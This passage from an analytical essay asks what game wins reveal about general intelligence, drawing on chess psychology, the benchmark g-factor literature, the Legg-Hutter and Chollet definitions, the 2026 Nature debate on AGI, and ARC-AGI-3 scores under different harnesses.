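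Pelrine beat a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start because he knew about a weakness in its play. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to beat the program, but his win came in something much closer to ordinary Go. The difference in handicaps therefore doesn't show that Pelrine is the stronger player.

### Human experts on unfamiliar ground

Human expertise is brittle too. In a classic study, *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master could place about 16 pieces after one look and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Later studies with more players found that masters keep a small part of their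 advantage on random positions.

Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces as single units. Much of their apparently powerful memory is therefore specific to the kind of chess positions they have studied. An observer who took the master's performance as evidence of an excellent general memory would have made much the same mistake as with DQN.

The parallel is limited because random positions are a drastic change that removes the structure the master relies on, while HackAtari's changes are mostly small and helpful. Chase and Simon also measured memory rather than play. A master playing on from a strange position still knows how the pieces move and can look ahead, so nobody would expect a beginner's result. By contrast, DQN did no better than random button presses on the altered Freeway.

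In a closer comparison, HackAtari reports that when the maze in Ms. Pac-Man changed, people's scores fell by about 37% after subtracting the score from random play, and DQN's fell by about 90%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired, or may have learned a safe route that no longer existed. Relying on such a route would be a shortcut. Machines are not alone in learning shortcuts, but people seem to differ from these agents in how much of their skill survives a change and how quickly they recover.

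### Agents trained on one game and general-purpose models

For an agent trained on a single game, these experiments greatly weaken the inference from a win to an ability. Training rewards whatever earns points in that version of the game, against those opponents. If tracking the ball and tracking the opponent's paddle earn the same points, we can't tell from the final score which one the agent learned. More training on the same game may not help, because both methods will still earn the same points. KataGo is a milder case. It clearly has broad and deep skill at Go, but the attacks show a weakness that wasn't visible in its win record.

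It is less clear what these results imply for general-purpose models, which none of the experiments above tested. These models learn from an enormous range of material, and a cue that works only in Pong is of little use across all of it. They can also read that the cars have stopped, or notice it and reconsider before acting, which the Atari agents could not do.

Large language models have broader abilities than Go programs and image classifiers, but Tseng and colleagues point out that they too can fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. A general-purpose model could do well on most unfamiliar games and still have a few serious weaknesses, as KataGo does in Go. Researchers have to directly measure how well it adapts, as ARC-AGI-3 is meant to do with games the model has never seen.

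## What a win shows about general ability, in people and in machines

Everyone judges how well a person would do one thing by how well they do another, and this usually works. Rodney Brooks used an example of this in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review to explain why people overrate AI. If a stranger in a foreign city gives confident directions that make sense, most visitors would also trust her to explain how to pay on the bus.

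His next example is a photo of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can describe it that way can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether you can eat one and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer any questions. Brooks complains that people see the machine's performance, the caption, and credit the machine with the competence of a person who could have written it. The word "learning" makes this worse because it covers things as different as learning to use chopsticks and learning the tune of a song. A headline about a machine that "learned" Go can lead readers to imagine a person learning Go.

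The idea later became the first law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and usually guess far too high. Some of the post's examples are out of date. Current general-purpose models can answer all the Frisbee questions, and the claim that language models cannot reason at all is very hard to defend now that such models have proved open conjectures. But the argument can hold even if machines are capable, because it only requires that the link between one ability and another be different in machines and in people.

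Brooks takes for granted that the inference works in people. For chess, at least, it works less well than most people would expect.

### How much chess skill says about a person

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Psychologists have found the same pattern many times since. They often summarise it with the first principal component, the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this component typically captures 40–60% of these differences.

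Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy that all the tests draw on. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test used a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. Either theory justifies predicting one of a person's scores from another. But if Thomson was right, the correlations depend on which small abilities people happen to have and which of them the tests share, so they might not hold for a new kind of mind.

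Chess skill correlates only modestly with other cognitive abilities. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) later corrected an error in how they had adjusted the sample sizes, which lowered the average to 0.22. After the correction, the correlations with reasoning about new problems and with short-term memory were still statistically significant, but those with acquired knowledge and mental speed no longer were.

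A correlation of 0.22 means that chess skill accounts for about 5% of the variation in general ability among the people studied (0.22² ≈ 0.05). A player whose chess is two standard deviations above the group's average is better than about 98% of the group. The best guess for that player's general ability is 2 × 0.22 = 0.44 standard deviations above the group's average, or between six and seven IQ points.

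The relationship is probably stronger than it appears in these samples. In the five studies that reported a full IQ score, the average was about 120, so the comparison was mostly between people who were well above average. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) also describes an earlier review in which chess players outscored people who don't play by about half a standard deviation. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a keen chess player is fairly bright. Knowing how well they play adds little to that guess, and seems to add least among the strongest players. In the original analysis, the correlation between chess skill and reasoning was 0.32 among players without an official ranking and 0.14 among ranked players.

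### Whether chess training makes people smarter

Even this modest correlation could arise because bright children are more likely to take up chess and keep at it. To find out whether chess builds a wider ability, researchers have to teach it to children who didn't choose it and then test them on something else. If learning chess improved their school mathematics, psychologists would call that far transfer, as distinct from near transfer between closely related subjects such as geometry and calculus.

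In early studies, children who had chess lessons scored on average about a third of a standard deviation higher on later tests than children who hadn't. But almost none of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the gain could have come from the novelty of the lessons, the instructors' enthusiasm or the teachers' expectations.

Sala and Gobet therefore compared chess with other games. In their first experiment, 233 Italian schoolchildren had 25 hours of chess or draughts lessons, or only their normal classes, and then tried six mathematics problems. After adjusting for age and earlier scores, the chess group solved 1.64 problems on average, the draughts group 1.75 and the others 1.83, differences that chance could easily have produced. In the second, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons. The class that kept its normal lessons did best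 and the Go class did worst, but each group was a single class, so the result is very weak evidence about the effect of Go.

In a much larger trial, of more than 4,000 children in England, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) also found no effect of chess lessons on mathematics, reading or science. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, the trial covered 100 schools, the children had 30 hours of lessons, and the tests came a year after the lessons ended. A review of chess, music and memory training, *Does far transfer exist?*, found smaller effects in better-designed studies and concluded that far transfer rarely occurs.

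The trials provide no evidence that getting better at chess makes a child better at much else, though thirty hours is a short course and nobody has randomly assigned children to ten years of serious chess.

People naturally assume that a chess champion can explain a rule, catch a bus and pick up a new card game, mostly because nearly every adult can do these things, including adults who have never played chess. An observer who knows that the champion is a person can assume all this before the first move, and the win adds a few IQ points to the estimate. When a machine wins, the observer lacks this background knowledge, which was the main reason for assuming that the human champion had these other abilities.

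### Hofstadter's forecast

One objection to this conclusion is that every human chess champion has had general intelligence, so perhaps playing at that level requires it, even if differences in intelligence don't decide which champion wins. In that case, a machine would need it too.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would be able to beat everyone at chess but do nothing else. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because chess bored it and it would rather talk about poetry. He offered this as speculation, but it was clear enough to be proved wrong.

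Deep Blue won the first game of its February 1996 match against Kasparov, who went on to win the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

Hofstadter had good evidence for keeping his idea of thinking and giving up chess as a test of it, though this can look like moving the goalposts. His theory implied that a program able to beat Kasparov would also be able to do many other things, and Deep Blue could do none of them. He would have had a much harder time dismissing a program that beat Kasparov and also talked well about poetry.

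### When one score predicts others

The best case for reading general ability from a single score comes from language models. Models that do well on one benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, tend to do well on the rest, just as Spearman found with people. In a 2024 study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the models' scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73.

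Several newer studies found that one factor dominates. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025) used the group's large collection of benchmark results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used public results for 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analysed the WILD dataset. Krakauer used the 19 models that had scores on each of five well-known benchmarks.

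| Study | What it covered | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---:|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | the WILD dataset | almost 70% |
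| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

Most of these figures are higher than the 40–60% typical of people, but the percentages need some care. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Five completely unrelated benchmarks would still give (1 + 0) / 5, or 20%, and a hundred would give 1%, so a short list of benchmarks raises the figure. The studies also used different statistical methods, so the table is better evidence that a large common factor exists than of the factor's exact size.

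Release dates inflate the correlations too. Among children aged 2 to 12, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Models also improve from year to year, so almost any test will rank models released between 2019 and 2025 in much the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks, and gives this improvement over time as a major reason for the high values. When Krakauer used four benchmarks to look at shorter periods, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after that. The last figure comes from only four models, so the decline may not be real.

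The common factor doesn't explain all the differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well, though some models do better in one area and worse in another than predicted. Epoch AI found a smaller second factor that separated models good at carrying out computer tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on this factor were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". *On the Measure of a Model* reports a bigger mismatch. Models that scored higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, were not reliably the ones that people preferred to use or that did best at practical jobs such as extracting names from text.

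### Why the models' scores go together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each needs separate work, but developers pay for work on all of them because customers want them all. The benchmark tables would look about the same in both worlds.

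If the deep explanation is right, a model that gets better at an unfamiliar game has probably got better at other things too. If the contingent one is right, its developers may simply have given it practice at games. Epoch AI takes the second factor as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models, as of 2025, had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Both explanations are probably partly right. Training on ordinary text improved models at dozens of language tasks that had each needed a specialised program, which is hard to explain if every ability has to be trained separately.

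Melanie Mitchell, whose list of fallacies appeared earlier, seems to contradict the benchmark studies. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she writes that people who have one skill often have similar skills, but that this doesn't hold for AI. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, and the models they tested did substantially worse.

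The benchmark studies and Mitchell can both be right, because they compare different things. The studies compare models with one another and find that the better ones are better at most things. Mitchell compares a model's strengths and weaknesses with a person's. Suppose every model was far better than people at algebra and far worse at spotting irrelevant details, but newer models were better at both. The two scores would correlate strongly across models, yet anyone who expected a model to spot irrelevant details as well as a person equally good at algebra would badly overestimate it. The correlation helps predict a new model's score on one task from its score on the other, but it doesn't justify the inference Brooks warned about, that a machine has the competence we would expect of a person with the same score.

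### Why this does not help a program trained on one game

None of these studies included a program like AlphaGo, and it isn't clear how they could have. As Epoch AI puts it, AlphaGo was superhuman at Go, but asking it to do anything else made no sense. It couldn't take a law exam, for example, so it has no score on one.

Also, a correlation measured in one group may not hold in another. Nearly all the models in these tables learned from overlapping collections of internet text, most have a similar design, and their developers were trying to make them good at everything. A Go program shares almost none of this. If we added 100 Go programs to the table and gave each a zero on every other benchmark, the strongest and the weakest would differ only in their Go scores, so Go skill among those programs would not predict any other score.

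For a general-purpose model, a game can be as informative as any other test. One of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's main factor is BALROG, in which models play video games and text games. Its weight in the factor was 0.27, similar to those of the coding and general reasoning benchmarks, which were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. So a language model's score at games is some evidence of how well it does on other tests, provided that its developers didn't train it specially for those games.

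### Legg and Hutter's definition

Two formal definitions of intelligence help to work out how much one game should count. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published the first in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they mean the range literally, since the measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that gives an agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. For an agent π, the definition is:

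intelligence(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

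Even perfect play in a game that takes 1,000 bits to describe can therefore add at most 2^(−1000) to the total, a number with 301 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

The same bound applies to every complicated task, so it isn't an argument against games in particular. Practising medicine surely takes more than 1,000 bits to describe, so it would count for even less. Under this definition, an agent can only get a high score by doing well in a great many environments, especially simple ones. A Go program's score therefore depends mostly on whether the ability behind its win also works elsewhere. A program that can only output a point on a 19-by-19 board will score next to nothing in most other environments, while one that worked out the rules of Go for itself might do well in many.

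The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or more exactly of the reference machine that runs the program, because this choice affects K, the length of the shortest program. Changing the machine changes every K by no more than some fixed number of bits, but adding just 100 bits to K divides the weight by 2^100. On a machine with a built-in command for Go, the game might take three bits to describe, giving it a weight of 1/8. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that this dependence makes the resulting ranking of agents entirely subjective. There is also no general method for computing K. The definition is useful for thinking about breadth, but nobody can use it to calculate how intelligent AlphaGo was.

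### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a very different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that, with enough training data, developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start (its priors), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised.

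A simplified version for a single task leaves out that last factor:

efficiency = skill / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems both reach 100 points at a game, A after 2 hours of practice and B after 900. If neither knew anything useful at the start, A's efficiency is 100/2 = 50 points an hour and B's is 100/900, or about 0.11. A is 450 times as efficient, though a match between them would be a draw.

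Suppose that A started with knowledge equivalent to 898 hours of practice. Both systems then score 100/900, and A's quick learning only reflects its head start. If the head start was equivalent to 5,000 hours, A scores about 0.02 and B is the more efficient learner. The practice times are close to those of the human tester and DQN at Frostbite, but nobody knows how many hours of Frostbite practice a human childhood is equivalent to. Chollet's full definition measures priors and experience in bits of information instead of hours, but nobody knows the size of a human's head start in bits either.

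The definition still explains why a match result is poor evidence by itself. The score gives only the numerator of the fraction. A report that a program beat a champion doesn't help us judge its intelligence in Chollet's sense unless the report also describes the training and what the designers built in. Even then it covers only one task, and Chollet wants an average over many.

The same machine can also do well under one definition and badly under the other. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation would do very well under Legg and Hutter's definition, which ignores where an ability came from, but very badly under Chollet's, because everything the table could do was there at the start.

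### Whether people are general

Both definitions raise the question of how general people are. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful sense. It says that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

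Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player of all time. They conclude that he isn't good at chess compared with computers. People in general are bad at it, and Carlsen is much less bad than the rest.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is extremely general because it can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

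Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can do well at only a fraction of possible problems, but that is an odd standard for general intelligence. Most possible problems have no pattern, so no learner could do well at them. General intelligence in the ordinary sense requires a wide range, not success at everything. People have that range, even if evolution limited it, and Deep Blue did not. Goldfeder and colleagues concede much of this when they praise people's ability to adapt. They would replace AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Like Chollet, they emphasize learning.

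The Carlsen example weakens one common argument from game wins. If people are bad at chess, beating the best of them is a less demanding test than it seemed in 1958, when Newell, Shaw and Simon took chess to be the core of human intellectual work.

### The dispute in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their case does not rely on any single result. The four researchers, from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.

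Chen and colleagues compare the evidence for machines with the evidence people accept for one another. People infer that a colleague understands something from conversation and from how the colleague solves problems, without looking inside the colleague's head. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second is expert work such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two.

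Chen and colleagues' argument depends on one system doing many different things, so it gives little support to treating a game win as evidence of general intelligence. They say that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite being superhuman at arithmetic, and Deep Blue was similarly limited to chess.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that even impressive performance on tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to good scores on tests. Developers can train models for a test, and a model that does well on it may do much worse when conditions change slightly.

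This is a fair warning about any particular benchmark, as the altered Atari games show. It is less convincing against a wide range of evidence, because a developer can't prepare a model for every question that millions of users will ask. It also doesn't explain new mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that models had solved some open problems, and nobody could have trained a model on solutions that weren't yet known.

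Quattrociocchi and colleagues' other main argument is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, without any wider understanding of what a person is. The paper also cites an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This doesn't quite support the conclusion that behaviour can't be good evidence, because unjustified confidence is itself behaviour, and the researchers found it by giving the models harder cases. The experiment suggests that people should test models more thoroughly.

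Philosophers raised further objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, then dismiss the requirement that intelligence have a body as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He added that treating people and machines differently isn't bias, because knowing that an answer came from an unaided human brain is evidence about what produced it, and we lack that evidence with a computer.

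Maudlin's second point is close to Brooks's and seems right. It means that a machine has to show more than a person would before an observer can draw the same conclusion, but it sets no limit on what a machine could show. The look-up table shows only that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. A table that could handle any conversation would, as Maudlin accepts, be too large to exist, so a real model has to produce its answers in some more compact way. The two sides disagree about whether that way deserves to be called intelligent.

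One of the commenters quotes a passage in which Chen and colleagues reject the kind of efficiency that Chollet cares about. Critics often say that children learn from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two do play chess equally well, but most people would expect the one who needed only a year to learn a game new to both of them faster.

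## Tests built from games the machine has never seen

The simplest way to compare how fast two players learn is to give them both a game that neither has seen. For decades, critics of game wins have wanted machines to face this test because it rules out the two usual explanations for an impressive win, which are that the program had practised millions of times or that its builders had designed it around the rules. The results mostly supported the critics for a long time, but that changed within a few months in 2026.

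### General game playing

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Barney Pell proposed that programs compete at games that another program had just generated. In 2005, Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford started an annual competition based on a similar idea, which it called general game playing. The organisers sent each program the rules of a game in a formal language and gave it a little time to prepare before the match. The programs' builders didn't know the game in advance, so they couldn't add an opening book or a hand-tuned evaluation function. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 by sampling lines of play, the method that was improving Go programs in the same years.

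One program could now play many games, which Deep Blue could not. But it received the rules in a form it could run, so it could simulate the whole game before its first move and never had to find out what a piece did or what counted as winning. A competition for simple video games, which began in 2014, withheld the rules, but agents in its main track could still try out moves on a copy of the game before choosing one. A person trying an unfamiliar game on a friend's phone has neither the rules nor a copy to test moves on.

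Language models posed a new problem because their training text covers almost every well-known game, including Pokémon, which many people watched models play in 2025. Greg Kamradt, who leads the nonprofit ARC Prize, argued in a talk summarised by AI Engineer that when a model plays a familiar game, observers can't separate what it learns while playing from what it learned in training.

Early in 2026, the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues claimed that language models would almost certainly fail at games they had never seen. At about the same time, Lance Ying and colleagues presented AI GameStore, in which language models write new versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, and people check the results. They made 100 games and tested seven leading models on short stretches of play. On most of the games, the best models scored less than 10% of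 the human average. The claim therefore fit the evidence at the time, and the first results from another test, ARC-AGI-3, seemed to confirm it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, founded ARC Prize with Mike Knoop. On March 25, 2026, it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that people designed by hand, each with several levels of increasing difficulty. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals, so they have to explore, work out how to win and apply what they learn to the next level.

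On each turn, the player receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. In one game, the player must discover that one action rotates a container, that another pours paint, and that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner. Another game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games wait for the player's next move, so reaction speed makes no difference.

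A 2025 preview of the test had included some games that a program could beat by random search, as ARC Prize acknowledged. Counting completed levels would reward that kind of play, so the score depends on how many actions the player used:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. Finishing in 5 actions earns only 100%, so a very good result on one level can't make up for failure on another, whereas it could in the Atari averages.

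ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the test has 135 games and that 458 people took part in the controlled study behind the human baseline. Descriptions of the baseline differ. In March, the technology news site The Decoder described it as the second-best result among ten players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave it as the median number of actions among the players who completed the level. The choice of baseline can change a machine's score a lot. If ten people finish a level in 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 28 actions, the second-best result is 12 and the median is 19. A machine that takes 20 actions then scores 36% against the second-best result and about 90% against the median.

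The launch announcement also gives scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI. The 100% means that people can solve all of the games, though many readers will have taken it to mean that an ordinary person gets 100%. The participants were members of the public, some of them failed levels, and anyone slower than the baseline lost points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48%. A machine that scored 48% would therefore have done about as well as the average participant, but a chart with "human" at 100% would show it at less than half the human level.

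### From below 1% to 100%

In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize studied 160 of the models' games to find out why. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Opus had identified what the rotating and pouring actions did by its sixth move in the paint game, but never combined them in a plan. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 suggested that a key-matching game might be Breakout, with bricks at the top and a paddle.

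ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models failed in different ways. Opus tends to settle on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 has more ideas, some of them correct, but doesn't commit to any. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but kept considering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines the dates and scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page with the figures ARC Prize has published for each harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the provider adapter uses the memory features offered by the model's developer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard-harness scores for the last three models, from results that ARC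 Prize released on December 4.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about June 1 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
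| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it must have been the adapter, since the model's standard score is 81.2%.

The early scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard prompt was rewritten around the beginning of June to explicitly invite models to pass notes forward. This may have helped the later models somewhat, but it could hardly explain most of the rise from 0.4% to 81%, because Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5% at about the time of the change.

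With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

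The comparison probably makes the machine look a little better than it should. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to finish quickly but no obvious reason to save moves. Pressing a button to see what happens is often faster than thinking about it. Neither the participants nor the models were told how they would be scored, but the models think at length before each move whether or not it saves time. Astra was also far more expensive. Its best run on the 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize keeps for scoring models cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, compared with $13 to $18 for a participant.

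Even so, Togelius's claim no longer holds for games of this type. In September, a language model learned dozens of games it had not seen before, using fewer moves than a typical successful player.

### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score in July and found two causes in the standard harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

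OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before. OpenAI also reports that Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

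This casts some doubt on the analysis of GPT-5.5. A model may keep returning to Tetris because it can't commit to an idea, or because it did not retain its reason for ruling out Tetris two moves earlier.

After GPT-6's launch, the technology publication TNW attributed its success to this kind of memory in an article headlined *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The correct comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. TNW is right about this, but its headline goes too far, because both the harness and the model made a large difference. OpenAI had already given Sol the same kind of memory in July, and Sol reached 38.3%, on public games that seem to be easier for it than the hidden ones. With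 reasoning kept, the score therefore rose from roughly 38% for Sol to nearly 100% for Astra.

The two harnesses measure different things, and neither gives the model's "true" score. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions and leaves each model to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage. The adapter tests the system that customers actually use. It is arguably closer to the conditions of the human study, because participants could remember their reasoning from one button press to the next.

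However, keeping the reasoning can't explain the whole gap. ARC Prize also ran Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none", and it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. That setting should leave little or no private reasoning to keep, so most of the 61-point difference presumably came from how the adapter handles the rest of the history. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

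Some harnesses do much more than store memories. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built one called Schema, which makes the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the figures somewhat. But Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the hidden games with the standard harness, so the reruns can't explain much of the difference.

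The people who designed the harness deserve part of the credit for such a result. They supplied the idea of writing the rules down and testing them, and ARC-AGI-3 was largely meant to measure whether a machine would do that unprompted. A harness may also help with only some games. The Decoder described an earlier hand-made one that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the developer reports them along with the cost. That seems a sensible rule, and under it Astra's 99.9% counts but Schema's 99% does not.

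Astra apparently needed less help of this kind. In its notes from the games, it used a compact code of its own to record where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in which order. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run programs, it wrote a solver for the maze game, then added one for combat and another for the patrols, and used a further program to compare its predictions with what happened. The later runs used tools that the human participants didn't have, so they belong in a separate comparison, but they reveal much more than a score would about how Astra was playing. They show that Astra wrote down rules for how each game worked and checked them, whereas nobody could tell from the Pong agents' results that those agents had been tracking the opponent's paddle.

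### Practice at similar games

Astra had not seen these particular games, but it may have seen others of the same type. ARC Prize had published 25 examples in March and offered more than $2 million in prizes, and any laboratory could have made thousands of similar games for training. A new game would be much less unfamiliar to a model trained on many small grid puzzles with hidden rules than to a person.

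*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) discusses this problem for the two earlier versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The report calls the problem knowledge-dependent overfitting, meaning that a model can do well on hidden puzzles because it knows so much about the public ones. Its example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the right colour for each number in its reasoning although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colours.

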